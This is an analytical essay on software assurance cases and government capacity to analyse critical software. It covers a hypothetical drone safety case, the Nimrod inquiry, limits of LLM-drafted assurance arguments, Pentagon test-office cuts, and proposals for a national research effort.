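Next, the assessor looks for anything that could make both sensors miss the same person. In every trial, the people and mannequins were in the open. A tarpaulin hides a person from the camera and blocks most of their body heat. If 1 in 1,000 occupied sites has someone under a tarpaulin, the aircraft will land on a person about once in 100,000 landings, a hundred times the limit. Multiplying the two miss rates was wrong because both depended on people being uncovered.

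Finally, the claim covers all daylight hours, but the testers tried the heat sensor only in the early morning. If the sensor misses everybody at noon in the dry season, when the ground is as warm as a person, and a tenth of landings happen in such heat, the rate even without tarpaulins is

0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1.1 in a million

or about eleven times the limit. The developer's test results could all be accurate, and the proof could be correct, but the case would still fail.

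### Evidence or a prescribed process?

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that developers of critical software should have to make a case like this. It asks for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. A claim must state the property, the assumptions about the environment and, preferably, a numerical level of dependability. Software is "guilty until proven innocent". Developers may use any method, but they must convince an independent reviewer.

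The National Research Council committee rejected the idea that software is dependable because its developers followed a prescribed process, and called some claims of extraordinary dependability based on process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". In a factory that makes identical parts, checking a sample shows how good the process is, and therefore how good the other parts are likely to be. But software teams rarely make the same thing twice, and even an organisation with an excellent process can produce seriously flawed software.

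Its alternative requires developers to build the case along with the software, because doing so afterwards usually costs too much. Each critical property should depend on one or a few small components, so that somebody can analyse them thoroughly. As a rule of thumb, reviewing the case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it.

Defenders of process standards can reply that civil aviation has an excellent safety record under them. The committee thought that much of the benefit of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, might come from the cautious culture it encourages. A standard also gives developers specific tasks, whereas the engineer Jack Ganssle found the committee's lack of step-by-step guidance "a bit frustrating". Inspectors can also check a list of required tasks more consistently than a different argument from each company.

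The reply is strongest where the product and its use change slowly. The Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air safety regulator, says in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that airlines, manufacturers and maintenance organisations can each make a separate safety argument because commercial flying takes place in a stable, well-understood context. Military aircraft do much more varied and dangerous work. A good record with airliners is therefore weak evidence about a new supply drone with a learned component. The assessor should still want a disciplined process, partly because it helps show that the tested software is the software in the aircraft, but the developer must also provide evidence about the aircraft itself.

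### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The fire did not involve software, but the mistakes in the aircraft's safety case could occur in a safety case for any system.

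BAE Systems and the defence ministry's Nimrod team produced the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE's predecessors had designed and modified the aircraft. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors that people who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
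|---|---|
| The affected area had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

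BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and the fatal hazard was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately concealed from its customer at handover how much it had left unfinished. The ministry's team then rated the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. But British Aerospace did not fit permanent in-flight refuelling equipment until about 1989, and the RAF began using the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s. Much of that record therefore came from an earlier version of the aircraft or from lighter use.

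BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some doubt about the fuel's source is reasonable. That doubt doesn't excuse the safety case, which credited the aircraft with fire protection that it didn't have.

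Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, involve operators and rename them "risk cases", so that people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009 (Haddon-Cave, 2009). In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) still called safety cases invaluable but warned that complicated diagrams of an argument can give false comfort.

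### Do assurance cases improve judgement?

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The Nimrod case fits this pattern. But one bad example can't show whether assurance cases generally improve or worsen decisions, and there is little direct evidence either way.

Much of the research describes what practitioners do. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports on 19 of them. Many used checklists, often based on published standards. Five described a review in which somebody checks at each step whether the lower claims support the one above. Others may do this without mentioning it, but a reviewer using only a checklist could easily miss the tarpaulin. A more useful study would give two groups the same flawed evidence, one as an assurance case and the other as an ordinary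 report, and count the flaws each group found.

Researchers also disagree about how to express confidence in a case. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) cites a survey which found that people mostly judge safety evidence in words, without calculating a figure. Numbers seem more precise, but they can be hard to interpret. Suppose a claim needs three supports, and the assessor is 95 percent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only

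0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86 percent

sure that all three hold. With 20 necessary supports, the figure falls to 36 percent. A second line of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence, but by how much depends on whether the two share an assumption.

In 2017 the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. They wanted more validation before anyone used such methods to help decide whether to field a critical system. A single score of 86 percent, for example, would hide that nobody had tested the heat sensor at noon. Until the methods have been validated further, it seems better to give numbers for things people can measure, such as a detector's miss rate, and describe the main remaining doubts in words.

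### Using AI to write and attack the case

An AI system can draft hundreds of pages quickly, but Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that this produces good assurance cases. Of the 14 works they reviewed, eight described tests of how well the idea worked. In some tests, researchers asked models about the notation, which online manuals explain. In others, they checked whether a model could reproduce small published examples, which might have been in its training data.

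Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers. The models found some real problems, but sometimes invented others or gave advice too general to use. All four are now well behind the best models, so newer ones probably do better. It is difficult to measure how well a model reviews because experts disagree about what makes a good criticism. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts rated AI-written doubts and agreed only weakly about their quality.

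In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Robin Bloomfield describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini for doubts about a real project. Their long lists included the general type of problem Bloomfield considered most important, but not the specific problem. Bloomfield used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many doubts remained, but called the result speculative.

In another trial, Gemini translated 285 real safety claims into a formal notation and changed or lost the meaning of 36, or about 13 percent. It often dropped qualifying words. If a model dropped "in daylight" from the invented aircraft's claim, the case would appear to cover night landings that nobody had tested.

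Bloomfield also worries that automation can replace the thinking that makes a case useful. Engineers learn about a system by struggling to explain why it is safe. Haddon-Cave made a similar criticism of the ministry's Nimrod team, which "outsourced its thinking" to other people. AI therefore seems better suited to attacking a case than to writing it, since a bad objection wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a plausible false statement can stay in the case for years. Someone still has to pick the serious objections out of a long list.

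### Independence and the Pentagon's test office

An independent assessor needs the time to examine the evidence, the expertise to find what is missing, and the authority to make a programme respond. QinetiQ's formal independence was of little use because its staff didn't read the reports. The FAA's specialists didn't know MCAS in enough detail to challenge Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX.

The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for this work. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. 106 of the original posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. GAO found that the office was back up to 45 posts by January 2026. The cyber assessment team had nine, one fewer than before, but the team covering land warfare had fallen from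 19 to five.

The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, ended or merged, while the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole reduction. But the list shrank by about a third while the number of posts fell by nearly two-thirds, which raised programmes per post from about 2.1 to 3.8. This ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff and contractors.

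Hegseth argued that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save over $300 million a year from an office that cost about $377 million, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. In November 2025 Hegseth said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has some force, because troops waiting for a new weapon may have to fight with a worse one. But faster approval helps them only if the weapon works, and less testing would not have fixed the F-35's 30R08 software.

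The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Ending a support contract also interrupted their access to test data for about two months. They feared that the military services might avoid some tests by using a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on that route.

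These officers have an interest in protecting their office, and GAO reported no confirmed case of a fielded weapon with a fault that the reduced office had missed. But such a case might take years to emerge, and fewer people are now looking for one. The Pentagon has also published little to support its side. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), lawmakers asked for the analysis behind the savings estimate and said the Pentagon had not provided a required assessment of the cuts' effects. Between Hegseth's order and this letter, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

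The evidence has also become harder for outsiders to check. On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a campaign group that has archived the reports. The National Research Council committee had argued that explicit claims backed by evidence help customers only if the evidence can be inspected.

### Accept, restrict, ask for more or reject

The assessor reports on the evidence, and the mission owner decides what risk to take. For the invented aircraft, the assessor has found a plausible way for it to kill somebody about once in 100,000 landings. If the fleet makes 20,000 landings a year, that would be about one death every five years.

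The mission owner could still accept the aircraft. If it replaced truck convoys in which two people die each year, using it might save lives even though it fails the original limit. But the mission owner should openly relax the limit and record why, rather than pretend the evidence supports the old one. The risk would also move from convoy crews to people at the posts, who may not have agreed to it.

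The service could reduce the danger with restrictions, by forbidding landings when the ground is warm and requiring someone at the post to walk over the site and radio that it is clear. If that person overlooks somebody under a tarpaulin one time in 100, the risk from tarpaulins falls to about one death in 10 million landings. The service would need evidence for the one-in-100 figure, and would have to make sure that people kept checking after months without finding anyone. Restrictions can also make a system almost useless, as they did with the Chinook Mk3.

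A mission owner who asks for more evidence should name the test and the result that would count as a failure. "Run all 3,000 recorded trials through version 5" and "test the heat sensor 300 times at noon" are useful requests. Another thousand uneventful flights would provide little evidence about tarpaulins unless testers placed mannequins under them.

Rejecting the system makes sense if no practical restriction is enough and the developer can't obtain the missing evidence. Rejection is least disruptive early in development, before the service has bought a fleet and closed its other supply routes.

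The best choice is probably to test version 5 on the recorded pictures and in flight, then approve it only for cool hours and sites that somebody has just checked. The approval should name that version and expire when the developer changes the software.

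## Building a national capacity to analyse software

An assessor can spend months on the invented aircraft, but an official responsible for hundreds of systems can't spend that long on each one. The official needs more analysts, tools that work on many systems, and rules that let agencies share both. US advisers have been asking for reforms to government software since the 1980s, and the Pentagon has often been slow to carry them out.

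### What earlier reports achieved

In 1987 a Defense Science Board task force under Fred Brooks concluded that the Pentagon's worst software problems were managerial rather than technical. It recommended buying commercial software where possible and developing the rest in stages. In 2000 another board task force reviewed six major studies and found that the Pentagon had carried out very few of their 134 recommendations.

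In 2018 the board asked for frequent small releases and for research into checking machine learning. The Pentagon created a separate purchasing route for software in 2020. But in a March 2025 memorandum, quoted by Ghormley and colleagues, it admitted that it still "struggled" to stop buying software as if it were hardware. These reforms were mostly meant to deliver software faster. Faster delivery gives assessors more versions to examine, so it can widen the gap unless their tools also improve.

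GAO's 2018 report on weapon cybersecurity described how testers using fairly simple tools took control of weapon systems and mostly went unnoticed. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. GAO made no recommendations then. In 2021 it asked the military services for clearer guidance on writing security requirements into contracts, and warned that the Pentagon probably knew of only a fraction of the vulnerabilities in its weapons.

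The White House's *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024) urged developers to use programming languages that prevent memory errors, and urged researchers to find ways to measure how secure a program is. A few months later, the Office of Management and Budget added formal methods and software understanding to its priorities for the fiscal 2026 budget. But the priorities came with no money, and a new administration took office before that budget was written.

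### The four agencies' call to action

In *Closing the Software Understanding Gap*, CISA and its partners attribute the gap to decades of spending far more on producing software than on understanding it. This is plausible, but they give no figures for either kind of spending. They want investment in software on the scale of the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $11 billion for research on digital hardware and $39 billion in incentives for factories and equipment.

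The agencies don't expect the market to pay for this. Large technology companies have found rigorous analysis worth the cost for some of their own problems, but their efforts fall far short of what the government needs. Ghormley and colleagues add that consumers will never pay for the rigour that a weapon requires.

The agencies illustrate the stakes with an estimate that poor software cost the US economy over $2 trillion in 2022. That total includes failed development projects and the replacement of old systems. Better analysis would prevent only some of these costs, and nobody has worked out what share.

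The agencies' claims about China and Russia go further than their evidence. Russia has demanded details of companies' software in return for access to its market. China's 2017 cybersecurity law requires a state security review of products that might affect national security, and obliges operators to give the authorities technical help. The agencies conclude that such policies let competitors know software more intimately than US test teams do. They also describe Chinese hackers who have broken into American infrastructure.

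These facts show that China and Russia have legal access to code and that China has skilled attackers. But an attacker needs only one weakness, so a successful break-in is weak evidence that the same people could find all the dangerous behaviours in a program. Access to the code doesn't guarantee finding them all either, as Britain discovered with Huawei.

The agencies propose changes in four areas:

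- **Procurement:** the government should use its purchases to reward suppliers that adopt better methods of analysis.
- **Law:** it should remove obstacles that keep operators from examining the software they depend on. The agencies don't name these obstacles, but many commercial licences forbid reverse engineering. As tools improve, policy should also require an adequate analysis before software enters a critical system.
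- **Research:** agencies should develop reusable tools, standard ways to exchange results, and models of how attackers might misuse a program.
- **Funding:** the money should last for years and also pay for university courses, research centres and international partnerships.

They compare the task to the Manhattan Project and the space race, but they don't name a lead agency or set a deadline.

### Britain's Huawei centre

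Britain spent years analysing the software of a single company. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its products for British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre oversaw it. The centre had a permanent team of analysts with access to source code.

In 2019 the oversight board reported that it could still give only limited assurance about the equipment. The analysts had trouble confirming that the source code they read matched the executables running in British networks. In one product they found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. An engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects.

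In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New US sanctions would have forced Huawei to change its chips and suppliers, and officials no longer expected to be able to manage the security risk.

The centre did give officials specific evidence of poor engineering, which is more than a supplier's attestation would have done. Its experience suggests that money and access aren't enough if the supplier's code is disorganised and its builds are hard to reproduce. It makes sense for US officials to require organised code and reproducible builds in the contract.

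### The 2023 workshop

The Sandia team's case for a national effort relies heavily on a workshop it organised in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2023. The workshop was convened by officials from CISA, the NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. More than 90 people from 19 organisations attended the open sessions. Between those sessions, 29 specialists from government and its associated research centres met privately for three days. Each had spent at least five years building tools to analyse what programs do.

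They answered a series of straw polls, and not everyone voted on every question.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What holds the field back more? | Technical obstacles: 4; other obstacles: 17 |
| How much could capability grow in ten years if the non-technical obstacles disappeared? | Up to 10 times: 5; 10 to 100 times: 13; 100 to 1,000 times: 4; more: 1 |
| How much could it grow if the only change were easy collaboration? | Up to 5 times: 8; 5 to 10 times: 12; 10 to 50 times: 4 |
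| How much funding does the field need? | The current amount: 1; 10 times more: 16; 100 times more: 9 |
| Have you made bad design choices in your tools to deliver quick results? | Yes: 25; no: 2 |

Ghormley and colleagues conclude that an improvement of 10 to 100 times or more is possible. The specialists wrote the questions quickly and voted in a single afternoon, and the Sandia team acknowledges that the process wasn't scientifically rigorous. The specialists also build these tools for a living, so they had an interest in saying the field needs more money.

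A bigger problem is that the question about capability had no unit. If it meant speed, a tenfold improvement would cut a year-long assessment to about five weeks, and a hundredfold improvement would cut it to under four days. Only the hundredfold improvement would satisfy the mission owner who wanted several applications cleared within a week. But a voter might equally have meant that tools could handle ten times as many programs, or answer ten times as many questions. The poll is reasonable evidence that specialists see a lot of room for improvement, but it is too vague to justify a budget or a target.

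The respondents' answers about their own work are more convincing. All 27 who answered a question about sharing tools or results had waited more than six months for permission, and 17 were still waiting. Twenty said they had stopped a project when its money ran out and were at least somewhat confident that they could have achieved much more with more time. Most of their funding came from agencies that expected results within one to three years, which leaves little time to build parts that others can reuse.

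### A council and a roadmap

The Sandia team recommends that the government declare software understanding a national priority and align agencies' rules so that their researchers can work together. It also recommends creating an executive council across agencies, with authority and money to direct research, maintain a shared plan and train more specialists. The team prefers a council to an existing agency because no single agency has the mandate or resources to cover everyone's needs.

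It suggests agreeing in advance which kinds of material researchers may share with which partners. If a tool reveals nothing about a mission, a researcher could then share it without waiting for a new review. This looks like the best place to start because it costs little and deals with a problem the specialists had experienced.

A tenfold increase in funding would be hard to spend well, because the number of people who can build such tools couldn't grow tenfold within a year or two. The Sandia team guesses that the 29 specialists were a quarter to a third of all such people in government and its associated research centres, which would put the total at roughly 90 to 120.

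Reusing tools is therefore central to the plan. Suppose agencies have 20 mission questions about each of 50 kinds of software. Building a separate tool for every combination would mean building 1,000 tools. Engineers would need only 70 parts if they could build 20 that each handle one question and 50 that each describe one kind of software, and if every question part worked with every software part.

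*Software Understanding for National Security (SUNS)* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2024) sets out eight research challenges in building this capacity. One is to model everything a program relies on while it runs. Windows alone offers programs thousands of functions, and an analysis tool can lose track of what a program is doing when the program calls a function that nobody has described to the tool. Another is to break a mission question into smaller ones that tools can answer. "Can the aircraft land after its camera fails?" might become "What values can the count of people take after a fault?" and "Which of those values allow a landing?" The other challenges include developing better mathematics for reasoning about programs and collecting test programs for which researchers already know the right answers.

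The roadmap gives no timetable or cost, but it proposes a first trial in which three research groups would try to answer three mission questions about three modest programs, each from a different field and running on a different system. The trial would test whether parts built for one problem work on another. If they don't, the roadmap says, the government may face "incredibly challenging policy decisions" about the risks of software. An official should want to see the results before committing money on the scale of the CHIPS Act.

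### What has happened since

In April 2026 NASA published a short response to the four agencies. It accepts their diagnosis, calls formal methods and advanced analysis "essential, not optional", and lists aims that fit the proposals, such as learning more about suppliers' software. It doesn't announce any funding, rules or deadlines.

The White House has put more effort into flaws that AI finds. On 14 July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerability reports from government and industry, decides which are most urgent and coordinates repairs. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury secretary to set it up with the voluntary help of AI companies and infrastructure operators. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury would manage it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability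 coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

A clearinghouse could stop several teams from searching the same code and help maintainers decide what to repair first. But Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that analysts immediately asked whether the programme would get flaws repaired as well as found. A month later, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations set priorities.

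The PHP case supports the sceptics, because the developers had known of a problem for months without agreeing on a fix. Another report wouldn't have settled the disagreement, although an official ranking might have made the fix more urgent.

Gold Eagle also has a much narrower purpose than the council the Sandia team wants. It deals only with vulnerabilities, while the council would cover every kind of mission question.

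On 9 November 2026 Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had led CISA's Secure by Design effort, launched the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit. At CISA they had helped persuade hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products, according to *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The institute wants software makers to take responsibility for preventing harm, which raises the question of whether a national effort should concentrate on analysis.

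### Is more analysis the right answer?

*Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) argues that the software industry rewards speed over customers' safety and leaves the burden to the people least able to carry it. The flaws AI is now finding are of types engineers have understood for decades, and better design could have prevented whole classes of them. On this view, paying thousands of analysts to look for preventable mistakes is a poor use of money.

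Ghormley and colleagues support building software better but give three reasons why that isn't enough. Governments already depend on a huge amount of old and third-party software. Customers ask questions that the original designers never considered. And a developer can unknowingly ship a sabotaged executable, as SolarWinds did.

These replies are strongest for systems already in service. For a new system, it is often cheaper to make the critical part small than to develop tools that can analyse a large one. The Sandia team takes a step in this direction by suggesting guidance on how to design software that others can analyse. In practice the two sides differ little, and Lord spoke on a panel at the 2023 workshop.

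Another alternative is to make manufacturers liable for the harm their software causes, which would give them a reason to simplify it and to buy better analysis. This might work well for cars or medical devices, but it would work less well for weapons, because US courts often protect a military contractor from claims over a design that the government approved. Courts also usually act after somebody has been hurt, and in cases like Toyota's they may struggle to establish what the software did.

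Software has brought enormous benefits without a general catastrophe, so some people may prefer to live with the gap, as society lives with car accidents. The Sandia team replies that the consequences of failure are growing. When the Therac-25 injured its patients, such machines gave only a tiny share of all radiotherapy, but today software controls much of what a country depends on. The team also compares the problem to cancer, which the United States has been fighting under a national programme since 1971. If better tools will take decades to develop, starting after a disaster would be too late.

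That is a good argument for starting research, but it doesn't show how much to spend. The gap is hard to use as a guide because nobody has measured it. The Sandia team illustrates it with two rising curves, one for the ability to produce software and one for the ability to understand it, but says the drawing is conceptual. The team also says nobody can know how far the gap will close until someone tries to close it.

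Officials could measure progress on a smaller scale by keeping a secret set of programs with known behaviour, giving analysts a week to answer a fixed list of mission questions about them, and repeating the exercise every year with new programs of similar difficulty. All 28 specialists who voted on the idea at the workshop wanted shared test problems of some kind. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge has done something similar for security flaws. The share of planted flaws that the competing systems found roughly doubled between the semifinal and the final, though the two rounds may not have been equally difficult.

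The contest also shows how quickly the 2023 estimates could go out of date. General-purpose AI has since helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP and prove a small operating system correct, so even without a new council it may provide part of the improvement the specialists hoped for. But AI also produces more software to analyse. A yearly test would show whether analysts are getting better at answering a fixed set of questions, but officials would also need to track how much new software goes into service without anyone asking those questions about it.
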